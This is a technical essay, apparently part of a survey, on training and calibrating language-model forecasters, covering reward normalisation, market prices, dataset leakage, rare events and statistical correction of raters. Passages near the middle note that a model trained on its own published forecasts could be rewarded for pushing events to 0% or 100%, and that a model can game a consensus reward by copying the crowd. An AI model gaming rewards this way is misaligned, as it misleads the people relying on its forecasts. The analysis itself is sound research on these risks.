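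Football may be especially noisy. A game has more than a hundred plays, but they all share one final result, so a thousand plays carry far less information than a thousand separate events. Group normalisation could also have contributed, if Singh and colleagues used it. In that case, replacing results with historical win rates would have reduced the noise and also stopped the normalisation's division from treating wins and losses differently, since a historical win rate is the same whoever wins the game.

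### Coin flips and market prices

The same ambiguity affects a more direct test of noise. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated the answers as probabilities. One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B earned more reward the closer it came to the true answer. For another version, Levy replaced each true answer with a weighted coin flip, so that an answer of 70 became 100 with 70% probability and 0 otherwise. A control version earned reward only for using the right format.

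After 512 problems, the version with the true answers got about 75% of problems exactly right. The coin-flip version got about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, and the control got about 67.5%. Levy concluded that noisy feedback was usually worse than none, and that known probabilities can make training orders of magnitude faster.

But Levy used GRPO with the division. With the division, the best response to a problem whose answer is 70 is to say 100, so the coin-flip version should lose accuracy even if the noise did no harm. The version with the true answers had fixed targets, which the division cannot distort in this way. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says that doing so weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. The experiment would be worth repeating without the division and with more than 512 problems.

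For real events, Levy trained the models on market prices instead of outcomes. The models read short news summaries about the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, and earned more reward the closer their forecasts came to the current price. The smallest model's negative cross-entropy, where higher is better, improved from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters finished at about the same level as the smallest, probably because the summaries limited what any of them could know. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down before a deadline. The trained model gave a breakdown before the deadline a probability of 100%, while the market gave it less than 1%.

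These scores measure agreement with the market, and market prices have their own biases. According to the survey, outcome rewards and market rewards "trade variance for bias".

Levy also tried training on outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, with old versions of Wikipedia articles as evidence. The models ended up answering 50% to everything, so training on outcomes can fail without causing overconfidence. Levy attributes the 50% answers to noise. Normalisation is an unlikely cause because it tends to push forecasts towards 0 or 100%.

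### Overconfidence without raters, and the available fixes

A model can become severely overconfident without any human rater. In the simulation, overconfidence was as large as the set-up allowed, so a model's overconfidence does not show that raters caused it.

But group normalisation can't replace raters as a general explanation for overconfidence. OpenAI reported GPT-4's loss of calibration in 2023, before GRPO existed, and Leng and colleagues trained their models with PPO. The distortion also needs a reward that varies with a random outcome. A reward model trained on raters' choices always gives the same answer the same score, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change how the answers in a group rank. If raters' choices have trained the reward model to score 95% above 70%, the policy is pushed towards 95% with or without the division. Normalisation is most dangerous when a developer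 replaces raters with real outcomes and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

Removing the division from GRPO is the best-established fix. It has a mathematical explanation, and controlled comparisons support it on simulated questions, gene experiments and news events. The code change is trivial, and developers who don't want to modify GRPO can use RLOO or PPO instead.

Other training choices can still interfere with a proper score. Turtel and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it trades honest forecasts against resemblance to that model. If the starting model is overconfident, the penalty helps keep the trained model overconfident. The choice of score also matters. The worst-calibrated of their five models, with an ECE of 0.095, was trained with a proper score that weights errors near 50% more than a thousand times as heavily as errors near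 90%. Such a score barely penalizes a forecast of 95% that should be 90%. The log score gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, but the main comparison had only one training run per rule, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

Discarding groups can also cause a bias. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, analyse the common practice of ignoring groups in which every answer earns the same reward. In the groups that remain, right answers to hard problems get too little credit on average, and wrong answers to easy problems get too small a penalty, even without the division. Their experiments concern right-or-wrong tasks, but a forecasting system that discarded groups with *little* variation would have a similar problem. Suppose the forecasts in a group range from 90% to 95%. Their Brier rewards differ by at most 0.0075 if the event happens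 and by up to 0.0925 if it doesn't. If the system kept only groups whose rewards differed by at least 0.05, the model would train only on cases where the event didn't happen, which would push its forecasts down however often the event happened.

The remedies for noise have less support. Historical rates worked in one sport with plentiful records, and the gradient mask helped in the same experiments. But the mask excludes the model's reasoning from training, so the model can't learn to reason better about the evidence. For questions with few precedents, the simplest remedy is still to train on more resolved events.

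## Questions that outcomes cannot settle, or settle only through people

Training on resolved events removes raters' judgments from the reward, but people still choose the questions, word them and rule on what happened. A proper scoring rule can't correct systematic errors in these steps, because it only scores forecasts against the rulings on the chosen questions. Some questions also never get an outcome that a developer could use.

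### The choice of questions

A model trained on outcomes learns how often events happen in its training questions, and that rate may be different for the questions users ask. Suppose half of the training questions resolve "yes" but only a fifth of users' questions do, and the news is equally informative about both. Given the same news, the odds of a "yes" are then a quarter as high for a user's question, so where the model has learned to say 70%, it should say about 37%.

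Questions written from news articles are prone to giving away their answers, because journalists mostly report things that happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) cite a dataset with a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. To measure how much the wording reveals, they trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without showing it any news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The same approach got only 55% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting site. A forecaster trained on the news questions could learn that oddly specific events usually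 happen, when in fact they usually don't.

Prediction markets cover some topics far more than others. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, count 614,883 Polymarket markets with at least one trade up to March 2026. About 52% concerned sports, 34% cryptocurrency and 5% politics. A model trained on a random sample of these markets could be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on questions about legislative bills.

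The outcomes of questions from one period also share causes. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on the coming presidential election. A forecaster who thought the election was a toss-up should have averaged over both results, but one who assumed a winner had an even chance of doing better on most of these questions. In a simplified version by Paleka and colleagues, the forecaster who averages has an expected log-score loss of 0.69 per question, while the one who assumes a winner has a loss of 0.64 if the guess is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best score may therefore keep one that guessed and got lucky. Testing on several periods, with a different forecast date for each, reduces this risk.

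People on forecasting platforms also choose which questions to answer, and Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* how this distorts scores. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to improve it only on questions with a true probability below 20% or above 80%, even if they know every probability exactly, so they have an incentive to skip the rest. A model that can decline questions has the same incentive if its developer averages only the forecasts it gives.

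### Dates that give away the answer

A dataset of resolved questions can leak answers if it includes events with deadlines still in the future. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. You can safely say yes, because otherwise the visitor couldn't grade your answer yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had answers that could be inferred this way. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. Turtel and colleagues did this for their Polymarket test by requiring that each question's scheduled close had passed.

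Questions that resolve early can cause trouble even after every deadline has passed. Sempere and Lawsen found the problem in 2021 in the scoring system of Good Judgment Open, which averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, which would close the question. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The expected loss from forecasting p during those weeks is

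0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p ≈ 74%, although the true chance is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen's solution is to weight each score by the share of the planned period for which the question was open.

A developer can make the same mistake when building a training set. If they draw one random forecast date per question between its opening and its actual resolution, 74% of the examples from the first two weeks will resolve "yes". A model trained on those examples with a proper score will learn to forecast 74%. Turtel and colleagues instead drew dates up to the scheduled close, which avoids the problem if the developer discards any date after the resolution.

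News articles can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024 and still found a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Correctly dated results can also give hints, because today's search engines rank the old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute.

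Leaks in the training data can produce overconfidence. Suppose articles that predict a bill's passage are right 70% of the time, but a fifth of those in the training set were edited after the vote and are always right. A model that can't tell which were edited will learn to forecast 76%. Resolution times can cause a similar leak. Polymarket resolves its markets some time after the event, so a developer who used the resolution time could ask a model to forecast something already reported in the news it was given. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rules.

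*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* treats knowledge stored in a model's weights as a separate kind of leakage, which can remain even after the articles are cleaned and every one has the right date.

### Rulings on what happened

Suppose a forecasting question is whether Congress will pass a bill by the end of June, and by then the two chambers have passed slightly different versions. Somebody has to decide whether that counts. On Polymarket, a participant proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone disputes it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the period for disputes lasts between two hours and two days. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on any dispute.

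*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that large token holders can influence the votes on how markets resolve. It also describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which had two declared winners although the market allowed only one. A model trained on such outcomes learns to predict the ruling, which usually matches the event but sometimes depends on the market's wording or the voters.

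Language models can resolve routine cases and leave ambiguous ones to people, but they also make mistakes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used an AI search tool to resolve questions written from news articles and found an error rate below 5%. Random errors of this size give an advantage to forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities, especially under the log score. If 5% of outcomes are wrong and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a formula in *Pitfalls* implies that a forecaster who never goes below 9% or above 91% will outscore one who always reports the true probability.

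### Market prices as targets

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on market prices, as Levy did, but the model then learns the traders' errors. The best-known error is the favourite–longshot bias, in which traders pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes and too little for bets on likely ones.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, measured the bias on Kalshi, an American prediction market, using 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Small errors in probability cause large percentage losses on such low-priced contracts. A contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, although it is overpriced by only two percentage points. Their regression over all prices implies that events priced at 5% happen about 3.4% of the time, and events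 priced at 95% about 96.5%. The prices are compressed like the beliefs of the imaginary rater who underestimated large probabilities, but more mildly, with a slope of about 0.9 instead of 0.5. The bias appeared weaker in 2025.

In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's study of 588 million Polymarket trades, the result for contracts below 10 cents depends on how one averages the trades.

| Method of averaging | Return to buyers | How often contracts won, compared with their price |
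|---|---|---|
| By money spent (return) or contracts bought (win rate) | −19.3% | 0.23 points less |
| Every market counts equally | −6.3% | 0.24 points more |
| Every group of related markets counts equally | +4.1% | 0.20 points more |

The second row shows a loss even though the contracts won slightly more often than their prices implied, because small errors on the cheapest contracts cause large percentage losses. The 19.3% loss is also uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero. Under all three methods, contracts priced at 90 cents or more won more often than their prices implied, but by less than one percentage point.

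The bias also varies between markets. It was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sports, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the reverse bias in some baseball and hockey betting. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites evidence that calibration changes with the time left until settlement, so a developer can't apply the same correction to every price.

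For most questions, these errors are too small to matter. A price that is 1.5 points off adds about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, while the trained DeepSeek model scored 0.039 worse than Polymarket's prices. Such a model could learn a lot from prices before their errors limited it. The errors matter more for rare events, where a price of 5% overstates a 3.4% risk by almost half.

People can also manipulate prices. Sempere and Lawsen describe a dubious 2017 poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead in Michigan's Senate race. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a bet on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70.

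### Rare events

Outcomes reveal little about small risks. Suppose an event's true chance is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%. The correct forecast's Brier score is better by 0.0003 when the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.0197 when it does, so its average lead is

0.99 × 0.0003 − 0.01 × 0.0197 = 0.0001.

On a single question, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.002. The average lead reaches twice its standard error after

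n = (2 × 0.002 / 0.0001)² = 1,600

independent questions. If the true chance is 2%, the correct forecast needs about 3,100. The log score doesn't help, since it needs about 2,000 questions in the first case. For a yearly risk to a country, 1,600 cases would mean following 100 countries for 16 years, and even that would be too few for wars or financial crises, which tend to come in clusters.

Mistaken rulings make the problem worse. If a resolver misjudges 1% of the events that happen and 1% of those that don't, an event with a 1% chance will appear to happen 1.98% of the time. Training on more of these rulings would then push the model's forecast toward 1.98%, nearly double the true probability.

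An average Brier score also gives little reward for improving on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on every toss-up scores 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups scores about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. A developer who cares about disasters would have to give those questions extra weight or score them separately.

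### What would have happened, and forecasts that change events

Some questions have no outcome even in principle. When a bill fails, its sponsor may ask whether it would have passed without a disputed clause, but nobody can observe that. The records of other bills can also mislead. Suppose sponsors drop such a clause only when a bill is in trouble, and this raises its chance of passing from 30% to 50%. Safer bills keep the clause and pass 70% of the time. A model that can't see which bills were in trouble will learn that bills without the clause pass less often. Its forecasts will be calibrated, but it will advise the sponsor of a troubled bill against a change that would help.

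Forecasting sites sometimes ask conditional questions, such as whether a bill will pass if its sponsor drops the clause, and cancel them if the condition isn't met. This doesn't remove the selection problem, because the only questions scored are still those where the sponsor chose to drop the clause.

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of Ebola, where different forecasts may lead to different responses and so to different numbers of deaths. The most accurate forecast might not lead to the fewest deaths.

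A proper score can reward a model for making events more predictable. Suppose a bank's chance of failing, q, rises linearly from 20% if a widely read model forecasts 0% to 80% if it forecasts 100%, because customters withdraw their money. For a forecast p, the chance is then q = 0.2 + 0.6p. Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting chance, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each miss the resulting chance by 20 percentage points, yet both have a better expected score of 0.20. This incentive arises when a developer keeps training a model on the outcomes of forecasts it has already published. Training on past events doesn't create it, because a new forecast can't change them.

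### Consistency checks

Even without an outcome, a developer can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, which is the rule behind OptimismBench's paired questions. Paleka and colleagues tested ten such rules. One, for conditional forecasts, is that the chance that a bill passes, multiplied by the chance that a court upholds it if it passes, must equal the chance that both happen. The researchers measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. A model failed a check if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

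By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting sites. Tested models that broke the conditional rule more also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Stronger models do better at most things, which explains part of the relationship. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

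Consistency checks are useful for spotting problems in forecasts, but consistency is a poor training reward. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. A model that always says 50% passes the check on opposites, although it fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%. A model with a coherent but mistaken view of the world can pass every check. For example, giving the bill a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing is just as consistent as giving 70% and 30%. A consistency reward could therefore correct a habit of giving high probabilities to whatever outcome the question names, but not general overconfidence.

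### Later judgments and longer horizons

For a question about 2050, a developer could reward a model for predicting the probability a panel of experts will give in 2028. This would work if the future panel were calibrated. If the panel is equally likely to give 40% or 60%, the best forecast of its judgment is 50%, which is also the right probability for the event. The panel will know more than today's raters, and it doesn't have to see the model's answer. But if the experts share a bias, the model will learn it, just as it would learn a rater's.

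No published experiment appears to have trained a language model this way. Levy's work on market prices is the closest, and it shows only that a model can learn to agree with a crowd. The easiest way to game such a reward is to copy the current consensus. Sempere and Lawsen prove that forecasters who report the crowd's average do at least as well as its members do on average, even if they know nothing about the question. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median. Copying also slows a crowd's response to news. If the experts read the model's forecasts, the experts and the model could reinforce each other's mistakes.

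The remaining option is to train on short-range questions and hope that the calibration carries over to long-range ones. OpenForecaster's calibration improved on tests unrelated to forecasting, but those tests had known answers and don't show what happens over longer horizons. Paleka and colleagues warn that success at short range may not predict success at long range. They add that training in date order mainly teaches short-range forecasting, because the model has already learned from events just before each question.

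Prediction markets give another reason to doubt that good calibration near a deadline implies good calibration long before it. Bürgi and colleagues describe an earlier study of the market InTrade, whose prices were well calibrated shortly before closing but showed a favourite–longshot bias much earlier. The bias may arise because traders value distant payouts less, which wouldn't affect a language model.

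A model that adapts to its grader could make more confident forecasts about 2050 than about next month. Developers could test whether calibration carries over to somewhat longer horizons by training a model only on questions that resolve within a month and scoring it on questions that take a year to resolve.

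## The case for keeping raters and correcting them statistically

A question about 2050 won't resolve in time to train a model, but people can give a probability for it today. If their errors are consistent, a developer can measure them on questions with known answers, called seed questions, and remove them from the other ratings. Psychologists and risk analysts have long corrected human forecasts this way, usually to inform decisions rather than train models.

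### Recalibrating a rater

The usual correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale. If b is the probability that a rater states, the corrected probability b̂ satisfies

ln(b̂/(1 − b̂)) = γ ln(b/(1 − b)) + τ.

A slope γ below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, a slope above 1 pushes them away from it, and the intercept τ raises or lowers them all.

Suppose that events a rater puts at 90% on seed questions happen 75% of the time. The rater's odds are 9 to 1, but the real odds are 3 to 1. With no intercept, the slope is ln 3/ln 9 = 0.5, so the correction takes the square root of the odds. If the rater later says 80%, or 4 to 1, the developer corrects it to 2 to 1, or 67%.

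The slope's accuracy depends on the seed data. If the 75% comes from 100 seed questions, its standard error is about 4 points, and the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75. The corrected value of the later 80% could then be anywhere from 61% to 74%.

Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, fitted such lines to volunteers' forecasts of real events and tested them on questions not used in the fitting. Correcting each forecast and then averaging the log odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a plain average. Allowing for differences between forecasters raised the improvement only to 28.2%. Either the forecasters made similar errors, or there was too little data on each person to measure the differences.

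Individual slopes can vary widely when there is little data. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, illustrate the fitting step with two experts who forecast the same inflation figure for the European Central Bank. The best slope was 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other, but a slope fitted to a single outcome mostly reflects luck.

### From a corrected probability to a reward

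A developer can reward the policy's forecast p with −(p − b̂)², where b̂ is the rater's probability after correction. The reward is highest when p equals b̂. Suppose the rater puts the bill's chance at 90%, and the policy could answer 95% or 70%. Without the correction, the overconfident 95% answer gets the higher reward because it is 5 points from the rater's probability, while the 70% answer is 20 points away. The correction turns 90% into 75%, so the 70% answer is now 5 points away, the 95% answer is 20 points away, and the 70% answer gets the higher reward.

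Like the historical win rates that Singh and colleagues used in place of football results, this reward can be much less noisy than a single outcome. Its correction comes from the outcomes of the seed questions, whereas PPO-M and PPO-C treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

But recalibration doesn't give raters any new information. If a poorly informed rater's corrected probability is 55% for events that a good forecaster would put at 80%, the policy will learn to say 55%. The best AI forecasters now roughly match teams of professionals, so training a strong model on ordinary raters' probabilities could make it worse, even if those probabilities are well corrected. Nobody appears to have trained a forecasting model on raters' corrected probabilities, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

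### Why an average may need the opposite correction

Combining several raters brings in more information, but it also changes the correction needed. Suppose an event starts at even odds and five raters each have a separate piece of evidence that justifies saying 60%. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply the odds, 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, and say 88%. The average of their forecasts is still 60%, which is much too cautious.

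Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give this as one reason to push averages away from 50%, which is called extremising. Their other reason is that probabilities run out of room at the ends of the scale. A forecaster who should say 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so random errors drag the mean towards 50%. The median mostly escapes this second problem but not the first. The formula for both is

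t(p) = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which is the log-odds correction with slope a and no intercept.

They fitted a to 80 two-option questions from the first year of a tournament on world events, with nearly 2,000 forecasters.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
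| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

An exponent of 2.43 turns an average of 70% into 89%. The experts needed less extremising, presumably because they felt they were missing less information. The corrected scores are calculated on the same questions used to fit the exponents, which makes them look a little better than they should, though one parameter can't overfit 80 questions by much.

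Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best exponent was below 1, probably because the original forecasts were far too extreme. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that extremising makes the forecast worse when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. If an event has a 60% chance and the average forecast is 40%, an exponent of 2.5 moves the forecast to 27%.

 

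An exponent fitted to tournament forecasts is a poor guide for correcting raters of language models, because these raters have all read the same arguments in the answer they are rating. When five of them say 60%, they may all be relying on one piece of evidence, and the right combined forecast may be little higher than 60%. A developer should fit the correction to whatever enters the reward, whether individual ratings or their average, because individual raters may need a slope below 1 while their average needs one above 1.

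### Bias, noise and information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting error into three parts. Its example is a bet that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, which has a base rate of 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is information. A forecaster who sees neither toss but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

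The full model has two hidden, normally distributed quantities. An event happens if the first is above zero, and the second is a forecaster's reading of the evidence. Bias is the difference between their means, information is their covariance, and noise is the rest of the variance in the forecaster's reading.

The model was applied to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 2011 to 2015, taken 30 days before each question resolved. A tutorial on probability, written largely to combat biases such as base-rate neglect, lowered the expected Brier score of people working alone by about 7%. Nearly all of that improvement came from less noise, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points, while less bias accounted for 0.8. Compared with untrained individuals, superforecasters improved by 23.5 percentage points through less noise, 15.0 through less bias and 8.1 through better information.

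In this model, "bias" means only that probabilities are too high or too low overall, and overconfidence is treated as noise, so systematic error may not be the smaller problem, as these figures seem to suggest it is. Random error can make forecasts too extreme. Suppose every event in a set has a 50% chance of happening, and a rater's random errors produce forecasts of 30% half the time and 70% the other half. The events rated at 70% still happen only half the time. Recalibration can remove this overconfidence even though its source is random.

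Averaging removes noise but not the other errors. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging untrained forecasters' probabilities improved their expected Brier score by 0.07 through lower noise but worsened it by 0.02 through greater bias and less information.

### Weighting raters by their record

Seed questions can also show which raters deserve the most weight. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, developed in the 1980s, experts give a median and a 90% range for quantities in their field. One seed question asked how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy, based on how often the true values fall in each part of the stated ranges, and another for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product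 of the two scores determines the expert's weight.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested performance weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set weights using about 80% of the seed questions in each study and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, although statistical accuracy was modestly lower (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights).

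Cooke and colleagues also tested whether good records were only luck by shuffling the answers among the experts on each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance would explain, so some experts are better than others, at least within one session.

The method suits raters less well than these results suggest. A yes-or-no outcome reveals less about a rater than a numerical answer does, so a developer would need many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* already describes the procedure as fairly demanding. Weights also can't remove a bias that all the raters share. If every rater gives the bill a probability between 85% and 95%, no weighted average will be as low as 75%.

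Raters who compete for a bonus on seed questions might also exaggerate to win it. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams in roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, and suspect that the superforecasters were exaggerating to finish first.

The Dawid–Skene model estimates raters' error rates without seed questions. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, using doctors' assessments of patients as the example. The calculation starts from a rough guess at each true answer, such as the majority's choice. It estimates how often each rater disagrees with those answers, uses these error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A and one who is right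 90% of the time chooses B, the odds favour B by 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1.

Estimating raters' reliability from their agreement with each other works if their errors are independent given the true answer and most raters do better than chance. A shared preference for confident answers makes their errors correlated. When most raters choose the 95% answer because it sounds expert, the statistical model treats their choice as correct and rates the few who disagreed as less reliable.

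### Scores that need no outcome

Some scoring methods try to do without outcomes altogether. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2020), Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen start from a verdict z that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability e whatever the truth, and L(p, y) is the Brier score of forecast p for outcome y, the adjusted score is

[(1 − e) L(p, z) − e L(p, 1 − z)] / (1 − 2e).

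For a forecast of 70% and an error rate of 10%, this gives a score of 0.04 if the verdict is "yes" and 0.54 if it is "no". When the event has happened, the average score is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.09, which is the ordinary Brier score. The errors cancel out on average, so the score is proper again.

This correction requires the developer to know the error rate e. If the assumed rate is 10% and the real one is 20%, a model will learn to say 80% about events with a 90% chance. For unresolved questions, the verdict has to come from other raters, and the method estimates their error rates from how often they agree. This estimate requires the raters' errors to be independent, as the Dawid–Skene model assumes. Raters who share a bias agree more often than independent raters would, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

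Peer prediction instead gives raters a reason to be honest. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed using each rater's report to predict another rater's report, and paying the first rater according to a proper score for that prediction. If the other raters are honest, a rater earns the most by being honest too, provided that the designer knows how the raters' impressions are related. But raters can also earn well by all giving the same answer. Later versions subtract the agreement that would occur between unrelated questions, so raters gain nothing by always giving the same answer. Raters who all follow the same cue, such as an assured tone, still get paid, and even honest reports carry any bias in the raters' impressions.

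### Changing the rater's task

Developers can also try to prevent errors instead of correcting them afterwards. Han and Budescu write that training people to be calibrated is difficult and often impractical, but has had some successes. One success is the Good Judgment Project, where Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list training among five drivers of accuracy. Its tutorial told forecasters to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Trained individuals had a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.21 for untrained ones, which is a small but useful gain for an inexpensive intervention.

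Asking raters for reasons against their answers takes even less work. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people became better calibrated when they wrote down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down reasons in its favour.

A larger change is to ask raters for a probability instead of a preference. The rater reads the question and some news, but not the model's answer, and states the chance that the bill will pass. The model's prose then can't influence the rater, and the developer gets the number needed for recalibration. However, raters have to do the forecasting themselves, which takes longer than picking an answer.

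Hiding the outcome from raters prevents hindsight bias and the habit of favouring whichever forecast named the event that happened. The developer can still use the outcome to grade the raters, so any question that resolves after the rating becomes a seed question at no extra cost.

### Language models as raters

Many developers now use language models as raters, and remedies for human errors don't reliably work on them. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 forecasting questions. Asking for pros and cons, or for an account of how the forecast might fail, did not significantly improve the forecasts. Warning the models about overconfidence left the average Brier score unchanged to three decimal places, and their forecasts stayed about as far from 50% as before. Telling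 them to reason in a Bayesian way worsened the score by 0.030.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in three older models. Prompts meant to reduce bias made the models much less likely to pick the first option in a list, but slightly worse on judgment biases such as anchoring.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) tested another remedy borrowed from people, which is to average several estimates. The models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave either one number or five numbers with weights. Of 45 preregistered tests, some of which concerned only the single-number answers, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something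 had happened and then asked how likely it was, requesting five estimates increased its error by about 10 points. The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

A follow-up experiment traced part of the harm to the request for weights. Asking for them raised the average error on problems with a known correct probability by 2 to 3 points, while using the weights instead of ignoring them changed it by less than 0.1. Better averaging therefore wouldn't remove the added error.

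The models also lacked some human biases. When base rates were laid out in tables, their single-number answers were almost exactly right. Four of the model configurations were told an outcome and asked to estimate its probability from the original situation alone. They gave slightly lower probabilities than they did without knowing the outcome, whereas people typically give higher ones. A correction fitted to human raters could therefore push a model's ratings in the wrong direction. Each model needs its own seed questions, and probably new ones after each update.

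### Belief and taste

The main objection to statistical correction applies to the data that developers usually have, which are comparisons. Suppose one rater believes that the bill has an 80% chance and grades forecasts by squared error. Another believes 70% but likes confidence, with the bonus λp from the earlier example and λ = 0.2. For forecasts above one half, the second rater's grade is

−(p − 0.7)² + 0.2p = −(p − 0.8)² + 0.15.

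The two grades differ only by a constant.

| Forecast | Believes 80%, no taste for confidence | Believes 70%, likes confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.0100 | 0.1400 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.1500 |
| 95% | −0.0225 | 0.1275 |

Both raters therefore rank all these forecasts identically. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they also have the same probability of choosing one forecast over another, because only the difference between the two grades matters. The developer couldn't tell the raters apart even with a million comparisons, or by asking how strongly they prefer one answer. But the developer needs to tell them apart, because the AI model should learn to say 80% if the first rater is well informed and 70% if the second is.

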